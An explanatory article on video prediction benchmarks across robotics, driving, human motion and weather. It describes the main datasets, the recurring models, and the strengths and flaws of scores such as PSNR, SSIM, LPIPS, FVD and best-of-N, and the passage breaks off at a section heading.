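# Video prediction benchmarks across robotics, driving, human motion, weather and climate: what they test and how they differ

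## What is a video prediction benchmark, and which datasets are used?

In video prediction, a machine learning model receives some frames of a video and produces the frames that come next. A video prediction benchmark measures how well a model does this by comparing its output with the video's actual next frames. Researchers in robotics, self-driving cars, human motion and weather forecasting use such benchmarks.

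The video doesn't have to come from a camera. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a paper on short-range rain forecasting, describes the input as a grid with several measurements in each cell, recorded at regular intervals. A colour film fits that description, with red, green and blue as the measurements, and so does a series of radar maps or a global record of temperature and wind. Researchers can therefore test the same model on clips of a robot arm and on maps of the Pacific Ocean, which is why many papers call the field "spatio-temporal prediction".

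### The task and the parts of a benchmark

A frame is an array of numbers with C channels, H rows and W columns. A grey image has one channel and a colour image three, while a weather map can have dozens. Tan, Li and colleagues, in *OpenSTL* (2023), define the task in these terms. The model F, with adjustable parameters θ, receives an array X of T past frames, of size T × C × H × W. It returns a prediction of Y, the next T′ frames, of size T′ × C × H × W. Training looks for the parameters that minimise a loss L, which measures the gap between prediction and truth:

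θ* = argmin L(F_θ(X), Y)

The T past frames are the context frames, and T′ is the horizon. "10 to 10" is shorthand for ten context frames and ten predicted frames. In a 10 to 10 test on Moving MNIST, a set of small grey clips of drifting digits, a model takes in 40,960 numbers and predicts another 40,960. A single frame of WeatherBench, a global weather dataset, holds about 2.3 million numbers. The data need no hand labelling, because the later frames of each clip are the correct answer. *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Prediction* (Oprea, Martinez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) classes the task as self-supervised learning for that reason.

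A benchmark consists of a dataset and choices about how to split the clips between training and testing, how much time passes between frames, how many frames models receive and must predict, and which score to compute. Changing any of these changes the test, even when the dataset's name stays the same. In OpenSTL, models receive 10 frames from KTH, a set of clips of people walking, boxing and so on, and predict the next 20 or 40. In *PredBench*, a later suite by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), they receive 10 and predict 10. WeatherBench varies more, and a "WeatherBench score" could come from any of three versions. One version in OpenSTL uses hourly data, handles one weather variable at a time, and has models predict 12 frames from 12. A second uses four variables at six-hour steps and has them predict 4 frames from 4. The PredBench version uses 69 variables at six-hour steps and has them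 predict 1 frame from 2.

Frame spacing can also change which model scores better. Wang and colleagues took models trained at the normal frame spacing of BridgeData, a robot dataset, and tested them on every second frame. They used FVD, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos and is better when lower. At the wider spacing, FVD worsened from 370 to 503 for the model TAU but improved from 527 to 342 for MCVD.

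The split between training and test data determines how the test clips differ from what a model has already seen. On KTH, researchers usually train on persons 1 to 16 and test on persons 17 to 25, so every test clip shows someone who is not in the training data. Many earlier protocols had no validation set, a third portion of the data used to choose between versions of a model without using the test clips. Wang and colleagues added one for KTH, Human3.6M, BAIR and RoboNet, among others.

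A score also has to be compared with a baseline. The simplest is the persistence baseline, which assumes that nothing changes and repeats the last context frame. It is hard to beat when little moves, and it is nearly perfect on a clip from a parked car. Wang and colleagues dropped such static clips from the driving dataset KITTI. PredBench compares twelve methods, all trained networks, and does not include persistence. Its tables therefore rank the models against each other but don't show how much any of them improves on a repeated frame.

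### One future or several

A deterministic model gives one future for each input, even when the context allows several. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to turn out black (0) or white (1). A model that outputs g has an expected squared error of ½g² + ½(1 − g)², which is smallest at g = ½, a grey that the pixel will never take. The expected error there is ¼, compared with ½ for guessing black or white. Oprea and colleagues trace the blur in deterministic predictions to this averaging, and the blur gets worse the further ahead the model predicts.

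A probabilistic model can predict several futures for the same input. Each prediction can be sharp, though any of them may be wrong. Of the twelve models in PredBench, only MCVD is probabilistic.

Some of the uncertainty in video prediction comes from not knowing what the person or robot in the scene will do. If a clip ends with a gripper hovering between two cups, a model can't tell from the frames alone which cup it will take. In action-conditioned prediction, the model also receives the upcoming actions, such as robot commands or steering. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes prediction from observations alone as p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ), where o is an observation such as a frame. With actions, it becomes p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ), where hₜ is the history of observations and actions so far and aₜ is the current action. Without aₜ, a model averages over the behaviour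 in its training data, which limits its use for planning. PredBench provides only frames, even for its robot datasets.

Testers can extend a model's predictions past its training horizon by feeding its outputs back in as inputs, which produces a rollout. PredBench uses rollouts to extend its ten-frame predictions on BridgeData and the driving dataset nuScenes to 30 frames, and to chain 20 six-hour steps on WeatherBench into a five-day forecast. Errors in early frames feed into later ones, so they tend to accumulate. Long horizons are hard in any case. When *PredRNN++* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) extended the horizon on Moving MNIST from 10 frames to 30, its model still outperformed the other models tested, but its images grew steadily blurrier.

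### What "world model" means

Papers on these benchmarks often call the systems "world models", a term with no settled meaning. Zhu uses it broadly, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of robotic manipulation, sets out narrower, competing uses. NVIDIA means systems that learn how environments behave and generate video of them. Other researchers reserve the term for action-conditioned video generation. Danijar Hafner and colleagues also require actions, but their models predict compact internal codes instead of images. A benchmark that scores frames can score such a model only if a decoder turns the codes back into images.

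Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) define the term even more strictly in *World Model for Robot Learning*. They require a world model to predict how a robot's actions change the future, in a form that helps the robot decide what to do, so generating plausible video is not enough. All these uses of the term involve predicting how an environment will change, often given an agent's actions. Every model in PredBench is a world model in that loose sense, but a network that only continues clips does not meet Hou and colleagues' definition.

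### The main datasets

The table gives the settings in PredBench, which covers the widest range of fields. Other papers use the same datasets with different settings.

| Dataset | What a frame shows | Channels × height × width | Context frames | Horizon in frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving MNIST | Two handwritten digits drifting and bouncing | 1 × 64 × 64 | 10 | 10 |
| KTH | A person walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving or clapping | 1 × 128 × 128 | 10 | 10 |
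| Human3.6M | A person in an everyday activity, such as eating or greeting | 3 × 256 × 256 | 4 | 4 |
| BAIR | A robot arm pushing objects | 3 × 64 × 64 | 2 | 10 |
| RoboNet | Robots of seven different types | 3 × 120 × 160 | 2 | 10 |
| BridgeData | A robot doing household tasks in kitchens and on tabletops | 3 × 120 × 160 | 2 | 10 (rollout to 30) |
| KITTI | The road from a moving car | 3 × 128 × 160 | 10 | 10 |
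| Caltech | City traffic from a moving car (testing only) | 3 × 128 × 160 | 10 | 10 |
| Cityscapes | Streets in 50 cities | 3 × 128 × 128 | 2 | 5 |
| nuScenes | The road from a car's front camera | 3 × 128 × 160 | 10 | 10 (rollout to 30) |
| SEVIR | Water in storm clouds, estimated from radar | 1 × 384 × 384 | 13 (65 minutes) | 12 (60 minutes) |
| WeatherBench | The global atmosphere, in 69 variables | 69 × 128 × 256 | 2 (six hours apart) | 1 (six hours; rollout to five days) |
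| ICAR-ENSO | Departures from normal sea surface temperature around the Pacific | 1 × 24 × 48 | 12 (one year) | 14 (14 months) |

PredBench also includes two traffic-flow datasets. TaxiBJ maps taxi movements in Beijing every half hour, and Traffic4Cast2021 maps traffic volume and speed in ten cities.

The frames are small by the standards of modern video. The original Caltech recordings measure 640 by 480 pixels, fifteen times as many pixels as the version in the table, and a distant pedestrian in the reduced frame may cover only a few pixels. Test sets also differ greatly in size. SEVIR has 12,159 test sequences, while BAIR and RoboNet have only 256 each. The weather datasets also differ in how directly they record the weather. WeatherBench comes from ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physical model.

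### The models that recur

Six models appear in many of the comparisons.

- **ConvLSTM** (2015) is a recurrent network: it processes frames one at a time and carries a memory forward. Shi and colleagues started from the LSTM, a standard recurrent design whose gates control what the memory keeps. They replaced its full connections with convolutions, so that the next state of each grid cell depends on the cells around it.
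- **PredRNN++** (2018) is also recurrent. It links two memories in series and adds a shortcut from late outputs back to early inputs, which makes long sequences easier to learn.
- **SimVP** (2022) has no recurrence. Gao, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *SimVP*, built it entirely from convolutions and trained it on plain squared error. It outputs all the future frames at once.
- **TAU** keeps SimVP's general layout but has a different middle section. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Attention Unit*, put in an attention module, which weights the parts of the input by their relevance. They also added a penalty for getting the changes between successive frames wrong.
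- **Earthformer** is a transformer, a network built mainly from attention, designed for weather and climate data. Ordinary attention compares every point with every other, and the cost grows with the square of their number. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Earthformer*, cut the block of space and time into small cuboids, applied attention inside each, and added a few global vectors to pass information between them.
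- **MCVD** is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the context frames, so different noise can lead to a different future. Voleti, Jolicoeur-Martineau and Pal (2022), in *MCVD*, generate frames in blocks and chain the blocks into longer videos.

### From small models to pretrained video generators

*Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs* (Srivastava, Mansimov and Salakhutdinov, 2015) introduced Moving MNIST to provide an unlimited supply of computer-generated clips. Shi and colleagues used a version of it the same year to test ConvLSTM. For most of the following decade, researchers trained a fairly small network from scratch on each dataset, and each group chose its own datasets, settings and scores.

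The results were hard to compare. The SimVP paper collected published errors on Moving MNIST and listed 103.3 for ConvLSTM, an older model, against 23.8 for SimVP. OpenSTL then tested both models in a single codebase and reported 29.80 for ConvLSTM and 32.15 for SimVP, which put the older model slightly ahead. PredBench reported almost the same errors, 29.63 and 32.23. Much of the original gap probably came from how people had trained and configured ConvLSTM, and little of it from the design.

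OpenSTL and PredBench are software suites that run many models under common settings. OpenSTL covers 14 methods and five areas (synthetic clips, human motion, driving, traffic and weather), and focuses particularly on whether recurrence is necessary. PredBench covers 12 methods and 15 datasets, adding robot data, storm radar and Pacific sea temperatures. It tests long rollouts, transfer to new scenes or datasets, and changed frame spacing, as well as ordinary short predictions. No single method ranked first in every test.

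The models in both suites are small. Those OpenSTL tested on Moving MNIST have 3 to 58 million parameters. By 2025 and 2026, robotics researchers often started from general video generators already trained on very large video collections, such as NVIDIA's Cosmos and the open model Wan. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a robot world model, describes the usual method as adding inputs, such as robot actions, to such a generator. *FutureWorlds* (2026) compares adapted versions of Cosmos (2 billion parameters) and Wan (5 billion) with smaller video predictors. One of its three test sets is the second version of BridgeData.

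*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model one starting observation and the full list of low-level actions that a real robot or human hand then carried out. The model has to generate the whole episode, which lasts about two minutes in the human-operated recordings. The benchmark compares the generated video with the recording on both appearance and physical outcomes, such as whether the gripper holds the fruit. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated recordings fail, so a model that always shows success will often be wrong.

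WorldOracle is an open-loop evaluation, meaning that it scores predictions on fixed, recorded actions, and the model's outputs do not affect what the robot does. In a closed-loop evaluation, a robot or simulator executes actions, the environment responds, and the score depends on the result. Nearly all the datasets in the table support only open-loop tests, because a recorded clip cannot show what would have happened after a different action.

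## How are predicted frames scored?

Open-loop tests score predicted frames against real ones. For camera video, researchers mostly report PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FVD. The first three compare each predicted frame with the real frame at the same moment, while FVD compares a set of generated videos with a set of real ones. *OneWorld* (2026), which presents a robot world model, still uses all four on BAIR and RoboNet. Weather researchers use other scores, such as CSI for rain radar, and latitude-weighted error and anomaly correlation for global forecasts.

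### Squared error and PSNR

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between predicted and real values. For a frame of N numbers, with real values yᵢ and predicted values ŷᵢ:

MSE = (1/N) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

PSNR expresses the same error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. If pixels run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB. A gain of 3 dB means the squared error has roughly halved.

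A video's PSNR depends on whether the frames' scores or their errors are averaged. Suppose one frame has an MSE of 0.0001 and the next has 0.01. Their PSNRs are 40 and 20 dB, which average to 30 dB, but averaging the errors first and then converting gives 23 dB. *GroundedDream* (2026), on training robots inside a world model, computes PSNR frame by frame, while *UniWorld* (2026), on real-time simulation, pools the error over each video before converting it to decibels. A perfect frame would have infinite PSNR, so *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) adds 10⁻⁸ to the MSE, which caps the score at 80 dB.

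PSNR also depends on how much of the picture moves, since a still background is easy to predict. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) therefore scored only the moving areas of clips from UCF-101, a collection of short videos of human actions. Even there, repeating the last context frame scored higher than a network trained on squared error, with 28.6 dB against 27.6 on the first predicted frame and 26.3 against 22.5 on the second. The paper's best network beat the repeated frame, with 32.0 dB on the first frame and 28.9 on the second.

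### Why squared error rewards blur

When a pixel is equally likely to turn out black or white, predicting grey gives half the expected squared error of guessing black or white. The same applies to whole objects. For example, a white ball covering 100 pixels on a black background may be equally likely to roll left or right, with no overlap between its two possible final positions. The table gives the squared error for this example, summed over the frame.

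| Prediction | Ball goes left | Ball goes right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp ball on the left | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| No ball | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A half-bright ball on each side | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Guessing the wrong side is penalized twice, because 100 pixels are white where they should be black and another 100 are black where they should be white. The average error is therefore no higher for leaving the ball out than for choosing a side, and drawing a faint ball on both sides halves it.

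Sharp predictions do even worse when there are more possible destinations. If the ball could end up in any of ten places, a sharp guess has an average error of 180, compared with 100 for an empty frame. The best prediction is ten faint balls, each at a tenth of full brightness, with an error of 90. The number of possible destinations usually grows with the horizon, so later frames tend to be blurrier.

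Training on absolute error instead of squared error helps only partly. Mathieu and colleagues point out that the best prediction for each pixel is then the median of its possible values. In the ten-place example, every pixel is black at least nine times in ten, so the best prediction is an all-black frame.

Their remedy was adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish real continuations from generated ones. That network can easily detect an average of two futures, because no real clip looks like it. Adversarial training and a penalty for losing edges together raised PSNR on the first predicted frame from 27.6 to 31.5 dB, though the improved network also had extra training on larger image patches. So making frames sharper does not always reduce pixel accuracy, at least when the baseline network's squared error is some way above the lowest it could reach.

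### SSIM and LPIPS

SSIM compares small patches of the two frames. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026), a test suite for robot world models, gives the usual formula for patches x and y:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. The factors containing C₁ compare brightness, and those containing C₂ compare contrast and structure. The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. A common choice is an 11 by 11 pixel window weighted towards its centre, with C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 for pixels between 0 and 1. The frame's score is the average over all windows. Identical frames score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1. Window size also differs between software implementations, and *UniWorld* uses 8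 by 8 blocks.

If the true patch has fine black and white stripes, a flat grey prediction with the same mean brightness has an SSIM of about 0.004, so SSIM is good at detecting lost texture. But if the prediction has sharp stripes with black and white swapped, the covariance is negative and SSIM falls to about −0.996. A model that picks one of the two striped arrangements at random will average about 0.002, no better than the grey patch. SSIM compares each patch only with the future that happened, so it does not solve the problem of uncertain futures.

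LPIPS compares frames through the features of a neural network trained on images, usually an image classifier called AlexNet. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the predicted frame and the real frame through the network, and record the features at several layers.
2. Normalise the features at each position, and subtract those of one frame from those of the other.
3. Multiply each channel's difference by a learned weight, then square and add up the results. The weights come from people's judgements of which images look more alike.
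4. Average over positions within each layer, and sum over the layers.

In the notation of *WoVR* (2026), another paper on robot world models, with F̂ˡ for the normalised features at layer l, wₗ for the channel weights and Hₗ × Wₗ for the layer's size:

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ_positions ‖wₗ ⊙ (F̂ˡ(x) − F̂ˡ(y))‖²

The symbol ⊙ means channel-by-channel multiplication. A blurred gripper produces quite different features from a sharp one, even if the average colour of the area is right, so LPIPS detects blur that PSNR can miss. LPIPS usually changes less than PSNR when an object shifts by a pixel or two, but a sharp gripper in a different place will still raise it. Papers don't always report LPIPS on the same scale. *OneWorld* multiplies SSIM and LPIPS by 100, so its LPIPS of 2.8 on BAIR means 0.028.

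Averaging PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS over frames ignores motion from one frame to the next. The average would stay the same if the predicted and real frames were shuffled in the same way. For example, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a clip that is 0.1 too bright throughout has a PSNR of 20 dB, and so does a clip that flickers badly because it alternates between 0.1 too bright and 0.1 too dark. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes this as a serious gap, since a world model has to produce a coherent sequence.

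### FVD

Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, proposed FVD to measure picture quality, motion and variety together. A tester computes it as follows:

1. Collect a set of generated videos and a set of real ones, all of the same length.
2. Run every video through I3D, a network trained to recognise 400 human actions in YouTube clips. Record the 400 numbers in its final layer, one for each action.
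3. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these numbers for each set.
4. Treat each set as a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in 400 dimensions) and compute the Fréchet distance between the two.

With r for real and g for generated, the formula is:

FVD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. The second term rises if the generated videos vary less or more than the real ones, so a model that produced nearly the same video every time would score badly, even if that video were flawless.

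FVD compares generated videos with real ones as groups, without matching each prediction to its own real continuation. If half the real balls roll left and half the generated balls do too, FVD can be low even when every prediction has the wrong direction. Because it needs no matching, FVD can score generators that have no context frames, but it is a weak check on whether a particular prediction is right. Unterthiner and colleagues found that including the context frames in the scored videos helps, because I3D's features then change when a clip jumps to something unrelated.

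FVD's assumption that features follow a Gaussian distribution is also doubtful. *Beyond FVD* (Luo, Favero and colleagues, 2024) tested I3D features from 11 video datasets, and all three of its statistical tests rejected the assumption for every dataset. FVD compares only the means and covariances of two sets of features, so it does not measure other differences between them.

The original evidence for FVD came from human raters. Unterthiner and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on BAIR and asked people which of two generated videos looked better. Among ten models with almost identical PSNR, FVD agreed with the raters in 81.0% of comparisons. Among ten models with widely varying PSNR, FVD agreed with them in 63.5% and PSNR in only 44.8%. When two models differed by less than 50 points of FVD, agreement with the raters was close to random, so viewers may not notice a reported improvement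 of 10 or 20 points.

### When the scores disagree

PSNR and FVD can rank the same models in opposite orders. In PredBench, Wang and colleagues report this for PredRNN++, a deterministic model, and MCVD, a probabilistic one.

| Dataset | Model | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIR | PredRNN++ | 21.10 | 0.8782 | 0.0838 | 691 |
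| BAIR | MCVD | 18.76 | 0.8414 | 0.0640 | 113 |
| RoboNet | PredRNN++ | 22.66 | 0.8490 | 0.1622 | 728 |
| RoboNet | MCVD | 18.28 | 0.7767 | 0.1462 | 288 |
| Human3.6M | PredRNN++ | 34.11 | 0.9837 | 0.0341 | 110 |
| Human3.6M | MCVD | 26.33 | 0.9410 | 0.0280 | 45 |

On BAIR, PredRNN++ has the best PSNR and SSIM of all twelve models, and MCVD has the best LPIPS and FVD. MCVD's PSNR is 2.34 dB lower than PredRNN++'s, which corresponds to about 70% more squared error. In Wang and colleagues' sample frames, PredRNN++ leaves ghostly traces around moving parts, while MCVD's frames are clear. This fits the ball example, because BAIR's robot arm moves unpredictably and the models do not receive its commands, so a deterministic model can reduce its squared error by averaging the possible outcomes.

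In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe a survey in which people compared predictions from four of the models. They sampled 15 sequences from BAIR, 15 from RoboNet and 5 from Human3.6M, and collected 100 questionnaires. MCVD had the top-rated prediction in 72.83% of the questions, PredRNN++ in 19.57%, Earthformer in 4.35% and TAU in 3.26%. Wang and colleagues conclude that LPIPS and FVD suit visual prediction better than PSNR and SSIM.

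That conclusion seems right for judging how a video looks. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had only 100 participants and little information about their backgrounds. The study also compares just one diffusion model with three deterministic ones, so it gives little guidance on choosing between two models that both produce sharp frames. A good-looking prediction may also show the robot's arm moving the wrong way, and whether any of these scores predicts a robot's success at a task is a separate question.

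### Best-of-N scoring

A probabilistic model can be penalised for a reasonable prediction. If it predicts a ball rolling left and the real ball rolls right, its PSNR will be poor, even though both outcomes were possible. Researchers often address this with best-of-N scoring, in which they draw N predictions from the same context, compare each with the real future and keep only the best score. In their BAIR study, Unterthiner and colleagues generated 100 videos for each context and kept the best PSNR and SSIM.

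This shows whether the model can produce the real future, but much less about whether it gives each future the right probability. Suppose the ball rolls left 99% of the time and right the rest, and each model gets ten tries. A model with the correct probabilities will miss the real outcome about 0.9% of the time, mostly when the ball goes right and all ten predictions show it going left. A model that treats the two directions as equally likely will miss it only about 0.1% of the time, so it gets a better score even though its probabilities are wrong.

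Thiede and Brahma (2019), in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, studied the same effect in forecasts of where cars and pedestrians will go. They showed that, for large N, the distribution with the lowest best-of-N error is approximately the square root of the true one, rescaled to sum to one, which gives unlikely outcomes a larger share. They checked this on a bell curve, scoring the closest of 256 guesses against 50,000 true values. The square root, a bell curve about 41% wider than the true one, scored best. The amount of extra spread may differ for video, which has thousands of dimensions, but the ball example shows the same incentive.

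Extra predictions can only improve a best-of-N score, so a best-of-100 score is not comparable with a best-of-10 score or with the score of a deterministic model's single prediction. In practice, nobody can pick the best of 100 predictions without already knowing what happened. Thiede and Brahma recommend also reporting how much probability the model gave to the true outcome. This is feasible for a car's position on a map at one moment, but very hard for a whole video.

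### FVD's bias towards single frames

FVD is much less sensitive to motion than its design suggests. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) made two distorted copies of a set of real videos. In one, they warped every frame of a clip mildly and in the same way, so the motion stayed smooth. In the other, they warped each frame differently, with slightly less distortion per frame, which produced severe flicker. The flickering copy scored better, with an FVD of 310.52 compared with 317.10 for the smooth copy, although most people would find it much further from the originals.

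They then repeated the comparison on six datasets, this time distorting both copies so that their individual frames were equally degraded. Flicker now raised FVD, but often not by much. The increase was 16.8% on UCF-101 and 3.6% on FaceForensics, a collection of face videos.

In another experiment, Ge and colleagues generated 16,384 videos with each of several models and froze every video on its first frame. They then selected 2,048 of the frozen videos to make FVD as low as possible. For DIGAN, trained on time-lapse films of the sky, ordinary moving videos scored 157.13 and the selected frozen ones scored 115.55. Nobody would select videos this way in an honest evaluation, but a set of still pictures can beat moving video on FVD.

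The cause appears to be I3D's training. A network can often recognise an action from the objects in view. For example, it can identify "playing saxophone" from the saxophone alone, however the musician moves. I3D could therefore do well in training without learning much about motion. Ge and colleagues replaced it with VideoMAE-v2, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of unlabelled videos. With VideoMAE-v2's features, DIGAN's moving sky videos correctly scored better than the best frozen selection (174.79 against 362.84, where lower is better).

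Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, published in October 2026, found where in the features the bias lies. The Fréchet distance is the average squared distance that points must move to turn one Gaussian into the other in the most economical way. If T(x) is the destination of point x, then the part of the distance that lies along a direction w of length one is:

FD(w) = E[(w · (x − T(x)))²]

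E means the average over the real set's Gaussian. The contributions along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole distance, so an FVD score can be broken down by direction.

Lee and Kim recreated Ge and colleagues' distortions on 2,048 clips from UCF-101. They identified the ten directions along which the features shifted most when the same distortion was applied to every frame (the appearance directions), and the ten along which they shifted most when the distortion was then made to vary between frames (the flicker directions). They measured how much of the distance between the real and the flickering videos lay along each group. With motion blur, 66% of the distance in I3D's features lay along the appearance directions and 27% along the flicker directions. For VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18% and 61%. The groups overlap, so the shares need not add up to 100%.

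In I3D's features, then, a flickering video differs from a real one mostly because its frames are distorted, not because they flicker. The same pattern appears more faintly in the output of a real video generator, ModelScope. In I3D's features, 29% of the distance lies along the appearance directions and 15% along the flicker directions, while in VideoMAE-v2's features just under 10% lies along each. Most of ModelScope's distance lies along neither group, so the decomposition explains the response to flicker better than it explains a typical FVD score.

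*Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) reports that FVD barely changes when a long video repeats its content unrealistically over time, and found the score most useful for comparing slightly different versions of the same model.

### Sample size and proposed replacements

FVD depends on the number of videos as well as their quality. Unterthiner and colleagues compared random groups of real videos from the BAIR dataset and got scores above zero. Small samples give noisy estimates of the mean and covariance, and the noise adds to the distance. The covariance matrix of 400 features has 80,200 distinct entries. With fewer than 400 videos, the estimated matrix cannot have full rank, so some directions in the feature space show no variation.

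BAIR's usual test set has 256 videos. PredBench's scores of 113 and 691 come from the same test clips, so comparing them is reasonable. Comparing the 113 with an FVD from another paper is much riskier, because that paper may use a different number of clips. *OneWorld*, for example, uses 2,048 generated and 2,048 real clips. Luo and colleagues also object to the common practice of getting more samples by cutting a few videos into many overlapping clips, because the repeated content biases the score.

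Image compression settings can also change FVD enough to make papers hard to compare, according to earlier work cited in *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes*. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* addresses this by compressing the predicted and real videos identically before computing FVD.

Luo and colleagues propose a replacement called JEDi. It takes features from V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, and that they had further trained to recognise hand movements. It also replaces the Fréchet distance with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a function k that measures the similarity of two videos' features:

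MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(generated, generated) − 2 × average k(real, generated)

The result is close to zero when videos from different sets are as similar to each other as videos from the same set. The features do not need to be Gaussian for this calculation.

On UCF-101, JEDi needed 700 videos to come within 5% of its value at 5,000 videos, while FVD needed 4,350. When Luo and colleagues slightly blurred test videos by amounts that varied from frame to frame, FVD improved from 64.7 to 60.4, while JEDi correctly worsened from 0.411 to 0.627. In a survey with 20 raters per comparison, JEDi matched people's rankings of several distortions better than FVD did. However, the distortions were artificial, and the survey used only 48 source videos.

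The choice of network seems to matter more than the choice of distance. Unterthiner and colleagues tried MMD with I3D features in 2018, and it agreed with human raters slightly less often than FVD. Luo and colleagues found that changing the features affected the results more than changing the distance. VideoMAE-v2 doesn't fully solve the problem, because in their tests slightly blurred videos also scored as closer to real ones with its basic version. *Fréchet Video Motion Distance* (2024) keeps the Fréchet distance but applies it to features that describe motion.

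None of these has replaced FVD. *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), which generates videos of car crashes, reports both JEDi and FVD, using as few as 200 generated videos. *GroundedDream*, from November 2026, still computes FVD from 400 I3D features per video.

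## What do Moving MNIST and the human motion datasets test?

Moving MNIST, KTH and Human3.6M are among the simplest datasets in OpenSTL and PredBench. In each, one or two figures move in front of a background that hardly changes. They test whether a model can continue a simple motion, usually for less than two seconds. The still background also raises scores more on these datasets than on the others.

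### How a Moving MNIST clip is made

MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A program makes each Moving MNIST clip by placing two of these digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, at random positions on a black frame of 64 by 64 pixels. It gives each digit a random direction and a random speed from a fixed range. The digits travel in straight lines for 20 frames, bouncing off the edges and overlapping where they meet.

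Let x be the distance from the left edge of the frame to the left edge of a digit, and v its horizontal speed in pixels per frame. The digit is 28 pixels wide, so x can run from 0 to 36. At each step:

x ← x + v; if x is now above 36, then x ← 72 − x and v ← −v

A matching rule applies at 0, and the vertical position works the same way. For example, a digit at x = 30 with a speed of 4 moves to 34. The next step would take it to 38, so it bounces back to 34, and then it returns to 30.

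Two context frames are therefore enough, in principle, to work out the rest of the clip, and models receive ten. Some uncertainty remains because digits that overlap for most of the context are hard to tell apart, and drawing them on whole pixels hides small differences in speed. Otherwise, each clip has one correct continuation. To predict it, a model has to separate the two digits, measure their velocities, reflect them at the walls and redraw them correctly after they cross.

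*Unsupervised Learning of Video Representations using LSTMs* uses Moving MNIST partly because the supply of clips is unlimited and the digits overlap and bounce. But the training and test clips normally have the same range of speeds and kind of shapes, so a good score doesn't show that a model could follow a faster digit or an unfamiliar object. OpenSTL adds two harder variants, one with items of clothing instead of digits and one with colour photographs as backgrounds.

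### When the bounces are random

*Stochastic Video Generation with a Learned Prior* (Denton and Fergus, 2018) introduced Stochastic Moving MNIST. The only change from Moving MNIST is that a digit bounces off a wall with a new random speed and direction. Its motion between walls is as predictable as before.

Denton and Fergus trained a deterministic network and a probabilistic model, SVG, to predict 10 frames from 5. SVG draws a random code for every frame from a distribution that a second network computes from the earlier frames. The deterministic network's frames stayed sharp until a digit hit a wall, then blurred. SVG produced sharp digits that bounced off in different directions. Denton and Fergus also ran 500 clips with different digits but identical motion through the second network. The distribution widened when a digit hit a wall, so the network had learned when the future was uncertain.

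The random version can also be used to test whether a model gives each future the right probability, because the true probabilities are known. This is almost impossible to test on real video, and best-of-N scoring is a poor measure of it. Denton and Fergus took clips with a single digit and located the digit in each predicted frame by matching its shape. They calculated its velocity from the change in position between frames, and used many samples to get a distribution of velocities. SVG's distribution, like the true one, was narrow before the first bounce and roughly uniform just after it, and it stayed close to the true distribution for many frames.

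Sampling is less useful on the original dataset, where each sequence has only one right continuation. In PredBench, the diffusion model MCVD has a PSNR of 19.12 dB on Moving MNIST, compared with 23.62 dB for PredRNN++, which corresponds to about 2.8 times the squared error. Unpredictable motion can't explain this gap, though it could account for much of a similar one on BAIR, where the robot's movements are unpredictable. MCVD's SSIM is only 0.6312, while every other model scores above 0.92. Faint noise in the black background may be partly responsible. With SSIM's usual constants, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 (about 8 grey levels out of 255) is enough to halve SSIM in a black patch.

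Yet MCVD has the best FVD of the twelve models, at 3. That result deserves little weight because FVD's features come from a network trained on videos of people. *Improved Conditional VRNNs for Video Prediction* (2019) warns that LPIPS and FVD may both be unsuitable for moving digits.

Even a fully determined future is hard to predict over a long horizon. *Stochastic Latent Residual Video Prediction* (2020) had models predict 95 frames from 5 context frames on the original, deterministic kind of clip. SVG averaged 12.85 dB and the paper's own model 18.25 dB. In clips with random bounces, SVG sometimes turned digits into different ones after they crossed.

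### OpenSTL's stress tests

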